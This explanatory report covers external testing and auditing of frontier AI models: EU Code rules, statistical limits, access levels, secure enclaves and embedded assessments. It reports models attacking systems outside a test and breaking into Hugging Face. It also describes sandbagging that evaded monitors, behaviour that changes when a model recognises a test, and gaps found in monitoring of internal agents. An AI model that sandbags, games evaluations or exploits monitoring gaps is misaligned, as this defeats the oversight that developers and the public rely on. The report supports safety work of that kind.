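UK AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. The instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked simulated targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute also looked for sabotage of AI safety research and found none.

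The two results are compatible, because a model can report data honestly and still overstep its instructions when a task is hard. They show how much a test's outcome depends on the situation the evaluator chooses. UK AISI noted that it had tested only a small range of bad behaviour. It also found that the model often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If the model attacked only because it had recognised the simulation, the test overstates the danger. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results.

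### When the Code of Practice requires outside testing

Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice makes outside testing the default for companies that have signed the Code. Independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk as part of the full assessment before release, in addition to the developer's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and adequate information security. The developer must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without their permission.

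There are two exemptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to the risk in question. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with its report already at the AI Office. The developer must know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

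- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On relevant short benchmarks, it scores no higher than the reference model, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards could materially increase the risk.

A new frontier model will often fail the second condition. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of biology questions, about the same on another, and better than any earlier model on two others. The condition applies to all relevant scores, so a developer could not rely on the lower scores and would have to argue that the gains were too small to matter.

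The exemption has weaknesses. The developer itself judges whether its model qualifies. A model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider tested it. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped, and the newer model can stay on the market in the meantime.

The other exemption applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues do not specify how large that allowance should be. A developer that finds no evaluator could therefore reach the same decision as it would have without the allowance, as long as it can defend its reasoning to the AI Office.

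Outside assessment was perhaps the most disputed measure in the drafting of the Code. It was still unsettled in March 2025, when the third draft was out and industry opposition was growing. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement for the think tank interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) proposed third-party assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They observed that EU law already requires outside checks on medical devices and machines, and yearly scrutiny of the largest online platforms. Small companies that build on a model also have too little bargaining power to demand proof of safety from its developer.

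The final Code largely matches Soder and Oueslati's proposal on the search for evaluators, since 20 business days is four weeks. But it exempts similarly safe models, which their proposal would not have done, and it covers only tests of the model, whereas they also wanted outsiders to review how the developer manages risk. The exemption may matter little for the most capable models, for the reason given above. The narrower scope matters more, because evaluators cannot tell from testing a model whether managers ignored a warning.

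### What zero failures can show

An evaluation can establish that a model is dangerous with a single success. Showing that it is safe is much harder, even if the test is perfect. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

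(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

A hundred trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. Apollo also ran 20,000 trials in which it explained to GPT-6 Astra what harm false data would do, and the model falsified nothing. By the same rule, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. That is low, but if users gave the model a million such tasks a day, a rate that high would mean 150 failures a day.

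Evaluators can rarely afford that many trials on long tasks. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs. At $168 per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's network, testing one risk in one setup would cost about $500,000.

Real misuse also violates the assumption of independence, because an attacker who is refused learns from it and tries something else. Once an attempt succeeds, the attacker can repeat and share it, so one success makes many others likely. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what people will do with the model, and no number of trials can rule out a method that no tester tried. Against a determined attacker, the 3/*n* limit can therefore be far too low.

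### Other reasons why a clean result can mislead

Outside evaluators often have little time. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's chain of thought at full testing speed on two of them. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. On UK AISI's network, a single run with the same model took a median of 42.6 hours, so three days is enough for one such run but not two in succession. Evaluators can run copies in parallel, but they have little time to study a surprising result and design a better test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that METR, Apollo and the US government's testing centre all lacked the time and access for rigorous tests.

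A test can also miss dangerous abilities if the evaluators don't elicit everything the model can do. OpenAI treats its ability scores as a lower limit because better prompts, tools or further training might reveal greater ability. UK AISI noted that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' performance, even after they had beaten the simulated network every time.

Sandbagging is harder to deal with, because the model itself holds back. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could underperform on purpose without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. The testers had asked for it, so the result isn't evidence that the model is inclined to sandbag. But it weakens one of the main ways of ruling out sandbagging, which is to look for signs of it in the model's reasoning.

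Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning showed such awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this level of awareness and the limited time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. These figures include only awareness that a model puts in writing, so they may understate how often it recognises a test.

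Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, reported that a model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and less when they increased that awareness. A good result may therefore partly reflect the model's awareness of the test.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026) surveys remedies for models' awareness that they are being tested. Developers can keep information about tests out of the training data, evaluators can suppress awareness inside the model, and both can make tests more like real use. OpenAI tried to make tests more realistic by replaying about 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools. Realism helps, but GPT-6 Astra still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done.

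Test results can also go out of date, because developers keep adjusting safeguards after release. SecureBio regularly reruns its biology prompts and has found both improvements and declines. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74%, probably because of a new or stricter filter. Grok 4.7's fell from 88.5% to about 80% between early October and early November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 kept refusing almost all hazardous prompts but answered 57% of the harmless ones, up from 37% a week earlier.

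Testing only the finished model comes too late. The OpenAI agent became involved in the Hugging Face hack much earlier in development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught this. A model can do damage inside the company long before outsiders normally see it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors its own use of the model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside developers during development, with the same access as employees.

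## How much access, data and computing power evaluators need

Outside evaluators can usually do little more than question a model and read its replies, sometimes with the chain of thought. If they could look inside the model or train it further, they might catch problems that the replies may not reveal, such as sandbagging. Developers resist deeper access because it exposes more of what they want to keep secret. Evaluators may be able to make up for limited access with more queries or computing power, and in 2026 researchers began to measure how well this works.

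### What each kind of access reveals and exposes

A language model passes its input through dozens of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and the model uses those from the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks a token, and the process repeats. Evaluators can see only the final text, or also some of the steps that led to it.

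| Access | What an evaluator can do with it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Find dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards | Training data the model repeats; answers a rival could use to train a copy |
| Word probabilities | Measure performance with fewer queries | Clues to the model's size and architecture |
| Internal activations | Look for signs of lying or hidden knowledge | Sometimes enough to reconstruct parts of the model |
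| Fine-tuning (further training) | Bring out abilities the model hides or refuses to use | A model without safeguards, and the method for making one |
| Weights | Run any test, including automated searches for inputs that cause failures | The whole model, which a thief could run without safeguards |
| Training data and documentation | Trace problems to their source; tell reasoning from memory | Trade secrets, personal data and possible copyright violations |

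Black-box access lets evaluators see only a model's answers, white-box access gives them full access to its weights, and grey-box access covers anything in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) added the term "outside-the-box" for access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Evaluators need fewer queries if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice question right 70% of the time. An evaluator who sees only its answers has to estimate that rate by asking repeatedly, and after 100 tries the estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With word probabilities, the evaluator can read off the 70% after asking once. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025)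 lists this among the reasons to share word probabilities. The method works less well when a model reasons at length before answering, because the probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning it wrote on that attempt.

An evaluator with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search systematically for harmful inputs. Evaluators without the weights can get some of this benefit by searching on open models, because the inputs they find can also work on closed ones. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from such searches.

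Even with access to a model's weights, evaluators can't tell where an ability came from. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical drawings. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this looks less impressive if the training data contained many similar drawings, and an online forum does have a collection of animals drawn in TikZ.

### Whether answers alone are enough

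Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't test a filter separately from the model behind it, and has weaker evidence that a problem is absent. As an example, they describe an auditor who wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to suit users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect replies that look unbiased. Access to the model's internal activations would let the auditor check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, it is very unlikely to be tailoring its answers to them.

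In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) take a milder position. They regard black-box access as the minimum auditors need and ask in which contexts they need more. Black-box tests have advantages, since the same method works on any model and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

Casper and colleagues based their case on a survey of techniques. Researchers have since directly compared auditors with different levels of access, with mixed results. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a 2025 exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only ordinary online access did not.

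In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), deeper access helped less. One team built models that sandbagged, hiding their abilities by imitating weaker models, and another team tried to identify them under time pressure. The auditors classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could also train the models. Probes of the models' internals looked promising, but the auditors had trouble interpreting and validating them. Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a similar task restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. That may be enough for an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do, if someone can supply a correct demonstration.

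Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against a simple ranking in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text.

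Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best black-box tools. They raised the average success rate on one group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on another. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use a tool or to draw the right conclusion from its output. So the result may partly reflect the agent's skill, and a better investigator might gain more from the same access. The best tool also needs more than chat access, because it bypasses the chat format.

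### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues studied how much evaluators could gain from more access, data and computing power. Their simulated auditor, called a probe, was a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied the probe's access to the model, the number of queries and the probe's size, which represented computing power. For each combination, they trained the probe 64 times with different random seeds and tested it on new cases.

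| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to this query or to another? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Open language models from Mistral, Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen) |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three internal layers | Prediction, raw score, three internal layers | Reply text, word probabilities, six internal layers |
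| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

The fairness task uses mean absolute error, the average distance between the probe's estimate of the gap and the true gap. The other two tasks use AUROC. For lies, this is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect detection scores 1.

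Data and computing power mattered more than access for measuring fairness. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs.

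Detecting manipulated answers required access to more than the model's predictions. In this task, a dishonest developer replaces the model's answer with its answer to a similar query, chosen so that the prediction flips but the model's confidence looks normal. A probe given only predictions scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the probe's result, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, the layer nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

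For lie detection, the researchers used transcripts in which a language model judges whether a statement is true, sometimes under instructions to deceive that the probe could not see. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without internal access and about 0.06 with it. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

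Goyal and colleagues present the results as level curves. Each curve connects combinations of resources that produce the same score, much as a contour line on a map connects points of equal height. If a curve runs from high access and few queries to low access and many queries, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries, or the reverse. The scores below, all for the largest probe, show such trade-offs.

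| Model | Word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | One internal layer, 180 transcripts | One internal layer, 100 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.884 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.952 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.952 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.987 | 0.983 |

On Mistral, 180 transcripts with access to one internal layer were as useful as 3,000 with only the text and word probabilities. A developer that refused access to that layer would therefore have to supply about 17 times as many transcripts to make up for it. On Gemma the ratio was about 30. On Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts without internal access could not match 100 with it. A regulator therefore could not set one ratio for all models.

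These scores also apply only to the kind of lie on which the probe was trained. On other kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question whose answer would help with a weapon, and the model lied by choosing a different answer from its usual one, which looks a lot like sandbagging. On this test, probes with full access scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing and worse than with word probabilities alone, though they reached 0.74 on Qwen. Training on more transcripts often made probes worse at detecting new kinds of lie, probably because they became too specialised. An evaluator looking for an unfamiliar form of deception should therefore expect much less from internal access than the main results suggest.

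The study has other limits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features. The probes learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors often lack. A better method might also get more out of the same resources. The experiments did not test fine-tuning, full weights or training data as forms of access, and none measured a dangerous ability. The results give good reason to decide what auditors need for each kind of audit separately, but the numbers are not a guide to testing whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons.

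### Access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give evaluators adequate access but doesn't specify what counts as adequate for a particular test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access that would make this more concrete, each including everything in the one before.

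| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, chain of thought, versions from during training and without safeguards | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, design and performance of filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Word probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, responses of safety filters | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
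| AL3 | Activations, custom training methods, direct access to filters | Full internal test reports, composition of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. They interpret the Code as making AL1 the minimum for signatories, but the Commission, which can compel access for its own evaluations, may read it differently.

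In practice, outside evaluators often get less access than even AL1 calls for. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Apollo had even less time with GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI and Anthropic have already provided parts of AL2 by giving UK AISI and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

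Like Goyal and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues think that more of one resource can sometimes make up for less of another. Seeing word probabilities, for example, can partly offset a short test because the evaluator needs fewer samples. But some kinds of access can't replace others. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find from answers alone, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. Extra documents also help little if the evaluator has no time to read them.

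They consider AL2 feasible for developers and unlikely to pose significant security risks. This seems a little optimistic, since they also warn that word probabilities can reveal a model's architecture and that leaked fine-tuning data could help attackers. Their conclusion depends on how the access is safeguarded.

### Giving access without handing over secrets

One safeguard is a research interface through which evaluators run tests on the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues also describe a version in which evaluators write their tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. These interfaces are hard to design because someone can combine harmless-looking results to reconstruct part of the model. Developers therefore need a way to object to a request, and someone has to settle any dispute.

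Evaluators can also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear plant inspectors do. Temporary accounts, logs of every action and non-disclosure agreements reduce the risk further. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to show directly, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary. Employee-like access would give evaluators more access than any of these arrangements.

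All of these methods mainly protect the developer, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators also have information to protect. If test questions leak into training data, later models can score well from memory, and questions about weapons may themselves be dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs information that the other wants to hide.

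One possible solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read the contents. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The trial used GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

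Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, reported the first such test with a proprietary model and private questions. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the organisation MLCommons, which keeps a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI, Brundage's nonprofit institute, encrypted the questions and evaluated the model's outputs. A separate test with Singapore's AI safety institute used another private set of questions. The method works as follows:

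1. One party starts the enclave on a cloud computer. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of all the software in the enclave, and both parties check that it matches the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. A party may hide some of its code if the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
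5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results.

The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost. But the pilot fell short of the full method because AVERI accepted that it could not inspect proprietary parts of Google's software. Google also owned the cloud computer and ran the service that signed and verified the fingerprint. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude, but here the cloud provider was Google, the company the evaluators wanted to hide the questions from. An independent cloud provider and verifier would make the guarantee much stronger.

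The evaluators in the pilot worked with the model's outputs, so the enclave protected the questions but gave them no deeper view of the model. The model also fitted on a single chip, whereas a frontier model would need many linked enclaves. Trask and colleagues plan to try linking enclaves next, but they report that legal agreements and code review are now bigger obstacles to such tests than computing costs.

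## Auditing the developer from the inside

Secure enclaves and research interfaces can let evaluators examine a model more closely, but they provide no information about the company that runs it. Some severe risks depend mainly on how the company uses its models internally, how well it guards the weights, and how it decides whether a model is safe enough.

### Risks that tests of the model can't reveal

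Developers increasingly let AI agents write code, run experiments and help train other models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that these agents may have fewer restrictions than those customers use, and may be able to access model weights or start training runs.

An evaluator who tests a model over the internet would get the same results from two companies that run it with different safeguards. One company might run every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, and use software to monitor what it does. The other might give agents passwords to the servers that contain the model's weights and have nobody read the logs.

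Several real failures came from how developers set up or monitored their own tests. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the tests during which its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta misconfigured some of their own security tests, which let models reach the internet and break into other organisations' systems. Outsiders could not have found these mistakes by questioning the models.

A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely. But evaluators would struggle to verify the copy, and it would soon be out of date, because developers keep changing the tools, permissions and monitoring around their models. Tests before a public release also miss any model a developer keeps for its own use.

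Information security and safety decisions are just as hard to judge from outside. No one can tell from a model's answers whether someone has stolen its weights, or whether managers overruled the safety team to release it.

### What auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor looks at one component and draws a conclusion about everything, for example by inferring from a model's good test results that the company's safeguards are sound. Their audits would cover digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and four kinds of risk:

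- Deliberate misuse, for instance in cyberattacks.
- Unintended behaviour, such as a model that pursues the wrong goal and damages a user's property.
- Weak information security, which could lead to the theft of a model or of users' data.
- Social effects, such as addiction to AI.

For each kind of risk, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. A company can do well on one check and badly on the other. For example, a developer that admits it keeps unencrypted copies of its weights is making a true claim, but its security is poor.

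This work requires a lot of non-public information, including training processes, governance records, staff interviews, and figures on how the company allocates its computing power. Auditors would choose their own criteria, and the company could correct factual errors. The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public might get only a summary or a redacted version.

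An accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse when any of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as safety culture in depth, and return after a new release or a serious incident. Automated checks would monitor settings that change constantly.

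### The four AI Assurance Levels

An "audit" can be anything from a review of documents the company selected to a thorough search of its systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The access levels AL1 to AL3 in the previous section describe only what evaluators can see.

| Level | What the audit involves | Feasibility and recommended use |
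|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company; conclusions mainly about a particular system | Equal to the best current practice; a baseline for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust; the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
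| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Starting at AAL-1 is practical because the best outside assessments already reach that level. A developer can't object that nobody knows how to do one. AAL-2 requires more openness from the companies whose models could do the most harm, but existing methods are enough to carry it out. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and early pilots for the two highest levels.

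Deception is the main gap in this approach for now. An AAL-1 auditor depends heavily on what the company hands over, so a company that hides a bad test result might pass. AAL-2 makes this harder but does not rule it out. A clean result at either level is therefore more reliable for an honest company that may have been careless than for a dishonest one. This difference will matter more as audits become compulsory. An Illinois law, for example, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

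### The first assessments inside AI companies

An embedded assessment is one way to get the deeper access that AAL-2 calls for. Outsiders, usually working in the developer's offices, get access to its systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work.

METR carried out the first such audit at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, to find out whether harmful behaviour could go unnoticed. In some cases it could, because some agent activity was not monitored at all and the monitoring software could miss harmful actions in the activity it did check.

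Anthropic had not known about these weaknesses. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, which supports the argument that a remote tester would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours of hearing about it. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

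The pilot was a limited test of Anthropic's overall monitoring. It covered only some of the systems, and in its public account METR does not mention any check of what happened after an alert, such as whether the right person saw it in time to prevent harm. The full 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some METR staff received a copy, which was redacted.

Around the same time, METR gathered non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The four companies answered a detailed questionnaire about their internal use of AI. METR found that some developers track their internal computing power more thoroughly than others. Poor tracking is a safety problem because an agent could use the unrecorded capacity to keep running without anyone knowing.

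After the Hugging Face hack, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved. In October 2026, METR reported on a separate exercise in which one person from each organisation stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks. They too found several new vulnerabilities.

Small teams have found previously unknown weaknesses at both companies within weeks, which is fairly good evidence that developers' own testing misses things. These findings don't show how often internal agents misbehave, because the testers were looking for ways to defeat the monitoring.

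### Choices in designing an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues discuss seven questions that a developer and an evaluator have to settle. Two, the terms of the agreement and what the evaluator may publish, mostly concern independence. The answers to the other five determine what evaluators can find and who acts on it.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | The monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, model alignment, and other areas such as the protection of weights | At least the first three |
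| Where does the information come from? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come, if they can't stay? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | On a schedule, and after serious incidents or major changes |
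| Who must deal with serious findings? | No one in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, a government body | The safety employee, then the board; a government body as the practice matures |

To assess monitoring, evaluators would check how much of the agents' activity the monitoring software covers, how reliably it recognises harmful behaviour, and whether staff respond in time. To assess the limits on agents, they would test whether an agent can leave its sandbox or obtain passwords, data or computing power that its task doesn't require. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of these limits.

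To assess alignment, evaluators would test a model at several points during training, because bad behaviour can appear partway through and later become invisible. For example, OpenAI's o3 model showed awareness of being tested in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20% later. An evaluator who saw only the final version would not know when the change happened or which training data came before it. Evaluators could also ask the developer's alignment researchers whether their current methods will still work in three, six and twelve months.

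METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out a similar list, which covers alignment and whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and adds how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. Charnock and colleagues leave the protection of model weights out of their minimum, but list it among the high-priority additions that developers and evaluators can pursue at the same time. There is a good case for including it in the minimum, both because nobody can recover stolen weights and because Brundage and colleagues count information security among the four main risks.

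Evaluators learn the most when they have access to a developer's systems, staff and documents together. They can test a system directly to find out whether a safeguard works. Staff can explain habits and shortcuts that nobody has written down. The developer's own test reports may show that it tried only weak attacks. Comparing the three also makes it harder for a company to leave something out.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant requests for relevant information by default and give the evaluator a reason for each refusal. Even with this access, employees may censor themselves when an evaluator is present, or move a sensitive discussion to a channel the evaluator can't see.

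A visit of fixed length is easy to plan, but the investigation may need more time. The work at OpenAI was meant to take two days on site and took six. After a visit ends, the developer may also change its models and safeguards. A permanent team can follow these changes and check whether fixes keep working.

Some industries already work this way. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks, keeps examiners on site all year at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant. American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is present. Working alongside the people they inspect could make evaluators too friendly with them, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues based elsewhere review the findings.

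The timing of audits matters mainly where a permanent team isn't possible. If the developer decides when to invite evaluators, it may choose a time when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule removes that choice but gives the developer time to prepare. Visits after an incident or a major change are better targeted, although evaluators often depend on the developer to tell them about these events.

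International nuclear inspectors and food and drug regulators arrive unannounced so that the sites they inspect can't prepare for them. Charnock and colleagues think this would be difficult at an AI company, which has to vet visitors and arrange secure equipment. A developer could do both in advance for a named group of evaluators, so the difficulty seems manageable.

**Escalation.** METR's public account of its pilot doesn't describe a formal procedure for when Anthropic declined to fix a problem. Charnock and colleagues want one senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, to be accountable for the response. If the response is inadequate, the evaluators would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The developer would also publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will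 carry them out, and why it rejects the rest.

They would eventually add a government body for serious concerns that the company fails to resolve, but expect this to be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. The comparison with banks and nuclear plants is weakest here, because inspectors there work for public authorities and have a legal right to enter, whereas embedded evaluators are private parties whose access depends on a contract.

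### What companies have promised and begun

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside frontier companies. He asked every frontier developer to give them "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors decided. The evaluators would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the process that trains them.

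Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access as well. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing to anything specific.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it said that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead work on testing models, their alignment and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and no settled way of funding their work. Accenture is also a major business partner of Anthropic, and the two companies planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff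 to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and can work with internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and holding early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

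METR's first large study with this kind of access appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

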